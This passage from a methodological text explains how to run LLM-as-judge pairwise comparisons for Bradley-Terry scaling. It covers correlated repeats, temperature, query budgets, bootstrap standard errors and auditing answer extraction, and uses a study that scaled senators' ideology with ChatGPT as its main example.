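In the bottom row, the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Running 5,151 senator matchups three times then produces 15,453 rows, but no more information than the original 5,151. Maximum likelihood returns exactly the same scores, with standard errors that are too small by a factor of √3. (Under bias-reduced estimation the extra rows also stretch the spacing of the scores, because the penalty counts for less.)

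Recent methods still assume independence. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit a Bradley-Terry model with a position effect for each judge and treat answers as independent across pairs, orders and repetitions. Li makes a similar assumption when using repeats to estimate a separate error rate for each position. The assumption is correct if scores and position fully determine the probability for every pair, and it fails to the extent that something specific to a pair also affects that probability.

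Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeats correlate. Seven open models judged each answer to a reasoning question ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, for agreement with a reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeats, ρ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For gpt-oss-20b, ρ was 0.804, almost exactly the value in the worked example. Model size made no apparent difference to ρ.

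These were yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, and the correlation in a pairwise study may well be lower. Zhang and Martinez compared items only with others that had the same correct label, so their ρ partly reflects differences in item difficulty. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for part of this effect because it predicts mixed answers for close pairs.

A researcher can estimate ρ from a small set of repeats. If the fitted model gives an item a win probability p, two independent answers should disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected disagreement rate is the average of this probability over the repeated pairs, and ρ is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. If the model predicts that 20% of repeats will disagree and 4% do, ρ is 0.8. With 200 pairs asked twice, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.07, ignoring error in the fitted probabilities. The estimate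 is unreliable when those probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, because the method then divides one very small number by another.

### Three runs of the senator study

*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* ran all 5,151 matchups through ChatGPT-3.5 three times for each trait, at the default temperature of 1, and fitted a separate scale to each run. The lowest correlation between any two runs was 0.997 for ideology, 0.993 for gun control and 0.996 for abortion rights.

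The procedure is clearly repeatable, but repeated runs also reproduce any error that the judge makes every time. In the earlier example of 102 equally conservative senators, the scale reflected only alphabetical order, yet the win totals from two runs would correlate at about 0.98.

Much therefore depends on the order of the names, and Wu, Nagler and colleagues don't report whether it changed between runs. If the script drew a new random order each time, answers driven by position would have differed between runs, and a correlation of 0.997 would be good evidence that they did little harm. If the order stayed the same, the correlation is no evidence about position. The same goes for wording, since all three runs used the same prompts. (The comparison of "more liberal" with "more conservative" was a separate check, and it covered only matchups between the parties.)

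The correlations also can't be used to estimate ρ. In the alphabetical example, 21% of the individual answers would change from one run to the next, but the totals would hardly move because each adds up 101 matchups. The gap between the parties raises the correlations further. If the party averages lie four within-party standard deviations apart, as in the earlier calculation, the correlation of 0.993 for gun control corresponds to a still high correlation of about 0.965 within the parties.

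The extra runs probably reduced the effect of mistakes in extracting names from ChatGPT's prose answers. The team found occasional mistakes in a sample of the extracted names, and these did not recur in other runs. Pooling the three runs, as the team did for its final ideology scale, makes each such mistake count for less, but it also makes any standard errors from an ordinary fit too small.

### How often the answer changes

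Some judges are much less repeatable than those correlations might suggest. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench with the same prompts and settings, allowing "tie" as an answer. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of comparisons.

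Low repeatability makes repeats more useful. If we used these alphas as values of ρ, three calls would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.0 independent ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier studied a different task, judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run.

Verdicts tend to vary mostly on certain pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for their pair. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 28% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 34%. On another 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. The study randomised the order of the answers between calls, so these figures mix chance with position effects.

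On average, it took 11 calls for the majority to match the 50-call majority with 95% probability, and on the less stable half of the pairs even 50 were not enough. The study therefore recommends at least 10 to 20 calls per comparison when users need high confidence, and suggests 50 for borderline questions in high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. This advice suits someone who needs the right verdict on one pair, but it doesn't suit scaling, because a majority vote discards the size of the split. A pair that splits 26 to 24 has no stable winner, but the Bradley-Terry model uses the split as evidence that the two scores are close.

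Repeating a prompt 20 times also didn't show how a judge would answer a reworded prompt. The same study rephrased its question for ten of the pairs, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases across the two judges. Some of those pairs were close enough that the majority could have changed by chance, so wording may not explain all five changes.

Reasoning can make repeated judgements less consistent. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 31B reason before answering, the chance that two identical calls would disagree rose from 1.3% to 9.3% on a set of 32 items. On 80 new items, reasoning also raised it, by about 5 percentage points.

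### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at every step, so identical prompts should produce identical answers, and they usually do. They sometimes differ because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays this explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which other requests are in it.

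*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a difference in the last digit matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several types of hardware and batch sizes, and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise should therefore mainly affect close matchups if the judge answers with a single label. If the judge explains itself first, a changed word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion.

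In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of minority answers from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining minority answers may be due to the random order in which the options were presented. Companies update their models without notice, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), so a matchup repeated months later may be run on a different version of the model. The guidelines recommend recording the model version and the date, and keeping the raw outputs.

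The more serious limitation is that a low temperature removes only random variation. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 27B on 40 items with 48 wordings, both orders and four calls for each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced disagreement between two identical calls from about 35% to 0.6%, but disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points and disagreement due to order rose from 5.5 to 17.8. The results for Gemma 4 31B changed in the same directions but by much less, and its order effect barely changed.

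Lowering the temperature exaggerates whatever preference a prompt produces. Suppose one wording favours A with log-odds of 1 and another favours B equally strongly. At temperature 1, A wins 73% of the time under the first wording and 27% under the second. The model divides log-odds by the temperature, so at 0.2 these become 99.3% and 0.7%. Two calls with the same wording now agree 99% of the time, up from 61%, so a researcher who used only one wording would find the judge very consistent, even though the two wordings contradict each other almost every time.

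*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides further evidence that lowering the temperature doesn't remove position effects. For two Qwen3 models, the rate of inconsistent verdicts after a swap was almost the same at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. For the smaller model on the harder set of questions, it stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%. If sampling noise had caused most of these flips, they should have become rarer at lower temperatures.

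It is less clear whether temperature 0 makes individual answers worse. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning off sampling reduced accuracy on the summary task by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, but these drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs. The clearer problem for scaling is that a pair the judge would split 60 to 40 can come out 100 to 0, which hides how close the two items are.

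### Dividing a fixed budget of calls

Asking about new pairs, while any remain, is usually a better use of calls than repeating old ones. With B calls and m calls per pair, a researcher can cover B/m pairs. The variance of an average over those pairs is proportional to (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/B, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same pair. This is smallest when m is 1. For example, 20,000 calls on 1,000 items can give each item about 40 different opponents, or about 13 with three calls per pair. If ρ is 0.8, the second plan has 2.6 times the variance of the first. The two plans have the same variance only if ρ is 0.

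A new pair can add less information than a repeated one when its result is nearly certain. The information that one call provides about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.02 when the favourite wins 98% of the time. At ρ = 0.8, a second call about an even pair provides about 0.11 times as much information as a call about a new even pair, or 0.028 on the same scale. By this rough measure, repeating a close matchup is slightly better than adding a very lopsided one, but adding a new close matchup is much better than either.

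Messing, who also co-authored the senator study, tested how to divide a budget on the multiple-choice benchmark, where the right answers were known. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions first and then new wordings. Once the questions ran out, a plan with one wording stopped improving, while adding wordings eventually cut the error to about half the level at which the one-wording plan had stalled. No model acted as a judge in this test, but the arithmetic is the same.

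A second test by Messing did use judges, to rate whether chatbot answers were safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each, with no repeats, was projected to lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would have lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Using different models as judges has limits too, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten open models correlated at 0.21 on average, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is worth about two independent judges. A panel may still be better than ten calls to one model, which were worth less than two in the balanced data from Zhang and Martinez. However, a panel changes what the scale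 measures, since the scores reflect an average of several judges.

It is usually best to spend the query budget on new pairs first, then on swaps, which ask about the same pairs in reverse order. Swaps are still needed with current models. When *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reversed the order of research ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 kept only 72% to 76% of its verdicts on significance and clarity. If there are too many pairs to ask about in both orders, the researcher can randomise the order of each pair and swap a random subset to measure the position effect.

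The senator study used 15,453 calls on each trait. The same number would cover all 5,151 pairs in both orders and leave 5,151 calls to ask about each pair once more in a second wording, with the order chosen at random. Feng and colleagues also compared using four calls per pair on two wordings, each in both orders, with using them on four wordings, two in each order. Both plans cancel a constant position effect, but four wordings are better if wording changes the verdict more than it changes the effect of order.

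Some repeats are still useful as a baseline. In the JEV study, repeats showed that chance explained little of how often judgements flipped after the order was swapped. Comparisons of prompt wordings need the same baseline. When Feng and colleagues sent Qwen identical prompts under different labels, with two calls in each order, the usual measure gave a wording effect of 0.041 even though there was none. Correcting for chance, using the agreement between repeats, reduced it to about zero. A few hundred repeated pairs should normally be enough for this baseline.

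*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more calls to the items whose verdicts vary most. This minimises the largest error in any item's average rating, so it suits researchers who need every rating to be accurate. In a pairwise study, answers often vary just because the two items are close, and more calls to the same pair would mostly confirm that they are close.

### Resampling by matchup

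Researchers should treat the matchup as the unit of evidence when they compute standard errors, whatever mix of calls they use. One way to do this is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data. From 5,151 matchups, the researcher draws 5,151 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each matchup drawn keeps all its calls, including repeats, swaps and rewordings. The researcher refits the scale to this sample, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and uses the spread of each score across the refits as its standard error.

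Resampling individual calls would again wrongly treat repeats as independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows the same problem with panels of judges, where counting each vote separately made the variance 2.85 times too small. Its alternative test treats each pair as one observation. Cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group of observations, are faster to compute than the bootstrap. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied them to human votes on chatbot answers and found almost no change, because people rarely voted on the same prompt twice. A study that makes one call per pair likewise has no repeats to correct for.

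Resampling by matchup can't account for an error that all the matchups share. If every prompt uses the same wording, every resampled dataset does too, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about wording. More data can make this worse. Messing simulated studies that used one judge and one prompt to estimate the average verdict of three judges under five prompts. The 95% intervals contained the right value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the answer for that one judge and prompt.

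## Turning free-text answers into labels

The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to wins and losses, but a language model returns text. Answer extraction turns each reply into one of four labels: first item, second item, tie or missing. A researcher can search the text with a rule, ask a second model to read it, require the judging model to answer in a fixed format, or ignore the text and compare the probabilities of the possible first tokens. All four methods work on clear, well-formatted replies, so the choice between them depends mostly on how they handle other replies.

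### Two-step extraction in the senator study

When asked whether Ed Markey or Cory Booker was more liberal, ChatGPT-3.5 picked Markey in the first sentence of a reply several paragraphs long. It then went through Markey's record, described Booker as often moderate, and warned that politicians' views can change. Both names appear several times, and Booker's comes last, so a rule that took the last name mentioned as the answer would have recorded the wrong winner.

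*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* turned each free-text reply into a label by sending it back to ChatGPT with a second prompt. This prompt asked which senator the text described as more liberal, more progressive or less conservative, and told the model to return only the name. If the text called one senator more conservative or more moderate, the model was to return the other name. Otherwise, it was to reply "Tie". A short program then removed punctuation and titles such as "Senator", and the researchers fixed ties and odd answers by hand. For pairs of Republicans, a mirrored prompt asked for the more conservative senator. The prompts for gun control and abortion also told the model to ignore remarks about views changing.

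The rule about moderates works for a pair of Democrats, since the more moderate of the two is normally the less liberal. But the team used the same prompt for matchups between a Democrat and a Republican, where the rule can produce the wrong label. If a reply calls Joe Manchin more moderate than Ted Cruz, the rule labels Cruz the more liberal senator. The reply would probably also call Manchin more liberal, and then the instructions would support both answers and the label would depend on which one ChatGPT chose.

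Any errors of this kind would push moderate Democrats to the right. The finished scale does put Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, which the team finds sensible because Manchin opposes abortion and Collins is pro-choice. That explanation may well be correct, but the extraction rule could also have contributed. With the "more conservative" wording, the mirror-image rule would have pushed moderate Republicans to the left, yet the scales from the two wordings correlated at 0.997, so widespread errors are unlikely. Even with that correlation, a single senator's scores could differ between the scales by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Reading Manchin's replies against Republicans, about 160 over three runs, would show whether the rule affected his position.

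The "Tie" instruction also gives a refusal to compare two senators the same label as a real tie, because neither reply describes one senator as more liberal. The study doesn't report how many refusals there were or what rules the team followed when fixing them by hand.

The team checked a sample of the extracted names and saw no pattern in the occasional mistakes. This is good evidence against a major fault, such as a rule that fails on most replies, but weak evidence that the mistakes affected no senator more than others. The study doesn't report the sample size. In a sample of 200 replies, each of the 102 senators would appear about four times. If the extraction went wrong in a fifth of one senator's replies, the sample would contain none of those mistakes about 40% of the time.

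The mistakes did not recur in other runs, but that doesn't rule this out either. With a 20% error rate, a matchup that went wrong in one run would come out right in both of the others 64% of the time. ChatGPT also wrote new prose in every run, so a mistake caused by an awkward sentence would often not recur.

### Rules that search the text

A search rule takes little compute, always gives the same label for the same text, and is easy to inspect. Most of its mistakes come from words that appear for some other reason. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a grading script that looked for "CORRECT" before it looked for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the script labelled every negative verdict as positive and reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. This result was impossible because it meant that a very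 small model had made no initial mistakes on a trivia test. Matching whole words and checking for "INCORRECT" before "CORRECT" fixed the problem.

Shared names cause similar errors. A search for "Kelly" finds both Mark Kelly and Kelly Loeffler, who were on the list of senators. The list also included Tim Scott and Rick Scott. If the script chooses only between the two names in the prompt, a shared surname affects only the matchup between those two senators. If it saves the winner's surname and looks it up in the full list later, it can mix up the two senators' entire records.

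Many scripts try several patterns in turn. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, looks first for a verdict in a box, then for bold text and phrases such as "verdict:", and finally for the last appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. It takes the last match because a model's final statement is usually its verdict. This makes sense for judging one answer but works badly for comparisons, which often end by discussing the loser. Negation can also cause errors. "I wouldn't call Booker the more liberal of the two" contains only one name and the right adjective, so a loose pattern could wrongly select Booker. In a pairwise study, it is safer to record a reply as missing when it matches none of the stricter patterns.

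Rules can also be too strict. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) had 68 models judge whether pieces of code contained a security flaw and start each answer with a verdict line. A model scored a point for both flagging the flawed version of some code and clearing the repaired version. Ministral 3 8B often put its verdict in bold, and the search pattern missed it for 14.1% of the pieces of code. A more tolerant pattern reduced this to 0.5% and raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4%.

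### A second model as the reader

A second model can follow negation and work out which of two names won, but it adds errors of its own. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to extract answers from models' replies to opinion survey questions, using human labels as the standard. Searching for strings was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four. Fine-tuning it on 80 hand-labelled replies raised this to 96%, and using 1,000 raised it to 99%. These results suggest that a small set of hand labels is worth having, but they are a poor guide to how a modern model would do on pairs of senators, because the replies included many refusals and Mistral 7B is weak by current standards.

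More recent readers are much better when the reply contains a clear verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave the full analyses to three open models and compared their readings with the verdict lines. Median agreement was 99.9% for both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and 96.8% for gpt-oss-120b.

In nearly all of the remaining 3%, the disagreements came from gpt-oss-120b reading "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". With this reader, GPT-5.2's score fell from 11.1% to 6.4%. A researcher who saw only the agreement rate would probably have thought the reader was good enough.

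The readers also returned verdicts for replies that contained none. About 5,200 replies had no verdict line, and the three open readers returned an answer for all but 0.2% to 0.3% of them. Some of those replies reached a conclusion in the text, but others were blank. Grok 4.3, which read some of the same material, labelled all 86 empty replies "not vulnerable"; the instructions allowed only true or false. *xFinder* (2024), a model built to extract answers, has a label for replies with no valid answer, and any reader prompt should include one too. The prompt in the senator study allowed "Tie" but had no label for an unusable reply.

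A common compromise is to apply a rule first and use a model only when the rule fails, as *Promptception* (2025) did with GPT-4o mini. This saves money, but the extraction model then handles only the difficult replies, where its error rate is probably highest. If the judge writes vaguer answers about close pairs, more of the errors will fall on those pairs. Researchers should record which method produced each label so that an audit can check each method's labels separately.

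### Required formats and truncated replies

A label is easiest to extract when it appears in a fixed place in the reply. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether models could follow four answer formats, regardless of whether their verdicts were right. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in double brackets or in a JSON object (a standard text format with named fields). Asking for a verdict at the end of an explanation gave inconsistent results.

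Compliance can be much worse when the task is more complicated. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked twelve judges to compare pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Each call asked for five verdicts, one for each criterion, such as truthfulness or safety. These are some of the shares of verdicts that the team's script could read, alongside the judges' accuracy against human preferences:

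| Judge | Readable verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 27.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.7% | 25.7% |

The accuracy figures count every unreadable verdict as an error. About 41% of Phi-4-mini's readable verdicts were correct. It is still a poor judge, but a good part of the accuracy gap between it and Gemini comes from formatting. Counting unreadable verdicts as errors makes sense when ranking judges, but researchers running a scaling study need to know which matchups those verdicts came from.

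A service that offers structured output restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the reply must fit a given structure, such as an "explanation" field followed by a "verdict" field that allows only A, B or tie. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With structured output, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

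The 24% came from an unusual pilot setup that gave Gemini the smallest reasoning allowance it accepts. The study attributes the failures to replies that repeated themselves until they hit the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict that was supposed to come at the end. Structured output doesn't strictly prevent this, since a model can also repeat itself inside the explanation field, but it seems to have made the loops rarer and the verdicts easier to read.

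Ordinary replies can also hit the token limit, particularly when a model reasons before answering. In the samples Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, the share of GPT-5.2 replies without a verdict line fell from 19.3% with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 0.6% with 4,096 and zero with 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still lacked a verdict line in 11% of samples at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the largest limit 10% of the time. Harder matchups may lead to longer reasoning, so too low a limit could remove the close pairs, which carry the most information about spacing.

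A fixed format guarantees a label, but the label may not match the explanation. A version of gpt-oss-20b modified to remove its tendency to refuse gave the verdict "vulnerable" for almost every piece of code. The three open readers agreed with that verdict line for only 63% to 66% of the replies, because the analysis below it often supported the opposite verdict. A search rule would not have detected these mismatches.

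### The probability of the first token

With an open model, the researcher can get a label without generating a reply, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the researcher compares the probabilities of those two tokens and chooses the more likely letter, or keeps both probabilities as a measure of confidence. This takes one short call and never produces an unreadable answer. The method assumes that the model would have answered with one of the two letters.

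In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that the option with the most probable first token often differed from the option the model chose in its full reply. They asked six open models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed in up to 66% of cases. Many replies began with a phrase such as "Sure" or were refusals. The mismatch rate was much lower for the larger Llama 2 70B, at 13%. Telling models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

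On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when the team read its text and 34.9% when they used the first token. These models are now obsolete, and the exact rates don't apply to current judges. Using the first token can still fail in the same way whenever a model begins its answer with something other than the label.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, ending in "my answer is:", so that the label would be the natural next token. On MMLU, this raised the share of questions where the most probable token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 27.6% to 61.9% for Mistral-Nemo 12B and from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4 14B. Prefilling also requires a service that lets the user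 write the start of the reply.

The first token of a reply can match a label without being the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. In a pairwise study with the labels A and B, this mistake can only favour A, which usually marks the item shown first. The labels 1 and 2 avoid the problem. Names make poor labels when only the first token is read, because "Tim Scott" and "Tim Kaine" begin with the same word.

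Probabilities rescaled over the permitted answers can look normal even when the model was about to write something unrelated. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For Qwen3 4B, the most probable next token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases, so the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about one in a quadrillion, but dividing each number's probability by that total still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

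Averaged over three Qwen3 models, those forecasts separated questions the reader got right from those it got wrong with an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. Judges can face the same situation when the texts they compare contain questions or instructions. In OpenCompass, a toolkit for evaluating models, 27 of the 131 judge configurations quote a lettered question and then read the first A or B in the judge's reply.

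Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted labels before rescaling them. If the total is below one half for most items, the model was probably about to write something else. The comparison may still be useful, though. Llama 3.1 8B put a valid letter first on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, yet choosing the most probable of the four letters gave 63.1% accuracy, not far below the 68.4% it reached with prefilling. The researcher should check the first-token labels against some full replies.

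### Does a bare label change the judgement?

Asking for only a label makes extraction easy but removes the explanation, which may affect the verdict. The best large comparison involves ratings. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles for research quality from 1 to 4. They used a short prompt that asked for the score alone, and cut the reply off after five tokens. An earlier study used a standard prompt that left room for discussion.

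The bare scores tracked expert opinion less closely than the standard ones. But when Thelwall and Yang weighted the possible scores by their token probabilities, the short prompt did slightly better than the standard one. So the bare answer seems to have lost information that the probabilities could recover. The expert scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the study used each department's average, which makes small differences between prompts harder to interpret.

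Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges and found that asking for a written explanation before each pairwise verdict did not consistently improve agreement with people. The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. Judging each criterion in a separate call made little average difference without explanations, but it lowered every judge's score with them.

Showing the judge an example answer can bias it more than a format instruction does. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt with a dummy question followed by "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B's most probable first token was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only included an instruction to start with a letter. A pairwise prompt should therefore describe the format without filling in a winner.

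On this evidence, changing the format can change some verdicts, but nobody can predict whether it will improve them. Structured output with the explanation before the verdict is a reasonable default, since the model can still reason and the label is easy to find. A researcher who wants bare labels to save money can test about 200 matchups in both formats. If verdicts differ between the formats much more often than between two identical calls, the scale partly reflects the choice of format.

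### What label errors do to the scores

Suppose the extraction step names the wrong winner in a random share ε of replies. An item that really wins with probability p then appears to win with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With 5% errors, a true win rate of 0.99 becomes 0.941, and the log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.77. Close pairs barely change:

| True win rate | True log-odds | Log-odds with 1% errors | Log-odds with 5% errors |
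|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.90 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.50 | 2.93 |

With 5% errors, no item is expected to win more than 95% of the time, so the log-odds cannot exceed 2.94 however far apart two items are. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the expected order of the items stays the same, because each item's expected win total shrinks toward the middle by the same proportion. But the spacing between items changes, with those at the extremes moving inward the most. A researcher could easily conclude that the most conservative senators are closer to their colleagues than they really are.

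The errors also break the rule that gaps add up along a chain. If A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, then 5% errors shrink each of those gaps to 2.28, for a total of 4.56, while the direct comparison of A with C shows a gap of only 2.90. The fitted gap between A and C falls between these two values. The amount of compression depends on which pairs the researcher asked about, and at the same error rate, a study that compares mostly neighbours will have a less compressed scale.

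False ties also compress the scale. If a tie counts as half a win for each item, wrongly recording 10% of verdicts as ties compresses the scale exactly as much as naming the wrong winner in 5% of them.

Reversing the formula is possible, but it works badly where the correction matters most. With an observed win rate of 0.941, an assumed error rate of 5% correctly gives back 0.99. Assuming 4% gives 0.979, which puts the log-odds at 3.86, and assuming 6% gives a probability above 1. Improving the extraction is much safer than correcting the scores afterwards.

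Errors that favour one position are harder to recognise. Some scripts record a win for the first item unless the reply names the second, so every refusal, empty reply and cut-off explanation counts as a win for the first. If 10% of replies are unreadable, two equal items will each appear to win 55% of the time when shown first, which looks like a position effect of 0.20. At the Gemini pilot's 24% failure rate, the apparent effect would be 0.49. A rule that takes the first name in the reply can also favour the first item, since many replies begin by repeating the question.

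The pattern of flips can help distinguish a genuine position effect from a parser that counts unreadable replies as wins for the first item. Genuine flips become rare as the gap between two items grows, but parsing failures can affect any pair. Suppose the judge picks A over B 99% of the time in either order and 10% of replies are unreadable. A then appears to win 99.1% of the time when shown first and 89.1% when shown second, which implies a position effect of 1.30. If the estimated effect is much larger for lopsided pairs than for close ones, the researcher should check the parser before attributing the effect to the judge. Randomising the order of each pair turns these failures into random wins, which still compress the scale but no longer favour items that the script would otherwise always list first.

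Errors tied to particular items are the most likely to change a ranking. If the extraction step gives one in five of a senator's wins to the opponent, a senator who really wins half of the matchups drops to 40%, a fall of 0.41 in log-odds. One who wins 90% drops to 72%, a fall of 1.25. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because one senator out of 102 appears in only about 2% of the replies.

Missing answers can do the same. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its missing answers were concentrated on one topic. Dropping an item's missing matchups is harmless if the item would have won its usual share of them. But a judge may tend to refuse when the honest answer would name a certain politician as more extreme. If that politician would win 80 of 100 matchups and the judge refuses half of those 80, the remaining record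 is 40 wins and 20 losses, and the log-odds of winning fall from 1.39 to 0.69.

### An extraction audit

An audit is only possible if the researcher has saved the full text of every reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* kept generation and grading separate, so repeating the grading took only minutes once the parser was fixed. The label counts revealed the bug, and looking at them is the quickest check available. A count of zero for a label that should occur, or a judge that never produces a tie when the prompt allows one, is a good reason to read some replies.

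The next step is to label a sample by hand. A sample of 408 replies is enough to include each senator four times in first place and four times in second. If the extraction fails on a fifth of one senator's replies, eight replies have an 83% chance of containing at least one failure. The labellers should see the reply and the two names, but not the script's label. It helps to have two labellers, because a reply they disagree on may not contain a clear verdict.

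The sample should also cover the different forms that answers take. The categories in *xFinder* are a useful start: direct answers, answers that follow a set phrase, and restatements of the question as a claim. A pairwise study should add hedged answers, refusals, replies that name neither item and replies that stop in the middle. Many of these will be rare, so the researcher has to pick extra examples and then give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate. When Guo and colleagues checked their classification rules against human labels on 100 sampled replies, weighting the sample to match all 512 replies raised the agreement from 92% to 97.9%.

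A single accuracy figure hides most of what the audit finds, so the report should give the full error table. Suppose the 408 replies came out like this:

| Label by hand | Script: first item | Script: second item | Script: tie | Script: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 190 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second item | 14 | 176 | 4 | 0 |
| Tie | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| No verdict | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The script is right on 375 replies, or 92%. But it labels a win for the second item as a win for the first in 14 of 194 cases, and makes the opposite mistake in only 2 of 195. It also labels all five replies without a verdict as wins for the first item, and never uses the "missing" label. Part of any position effect in these data would therefore come from the script. The researcher should read the 19 replies wrongly labelled as wins for the first item, fix the rule, rerun it on all the replies and check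 it on a fresh sample.

Missing replies should be counted separately for each item and each order. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates refusals from malformed output and never assigns a malformed reply to the nearest label, so researchers can decide later how to treat each. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports extraction failure rates below 3% for all seven judges and shows that each type of failure was about equally common with original and altered inputs. A pairwise study can likewise compare how often each type of failure occurs in the two orders.

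A low overall rate of unreadable replies isn't enough, because those replies can be concentrated in a few prompts or names. In the first Gemini pilot with swapped orders, one of the 80 prompts produced no readable verdict in any of its ten runs and dropped out of that comparison. In the senator study, each name appears in 303 replies per trait. If 3% of replies were missing at random, a typical senator would have about 9 missing, and the highest count among the 102 senators would probably be below 20. A senator with 30 missing replies would need a closer look.

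## Recording ties, refusals and answers that flip with the order

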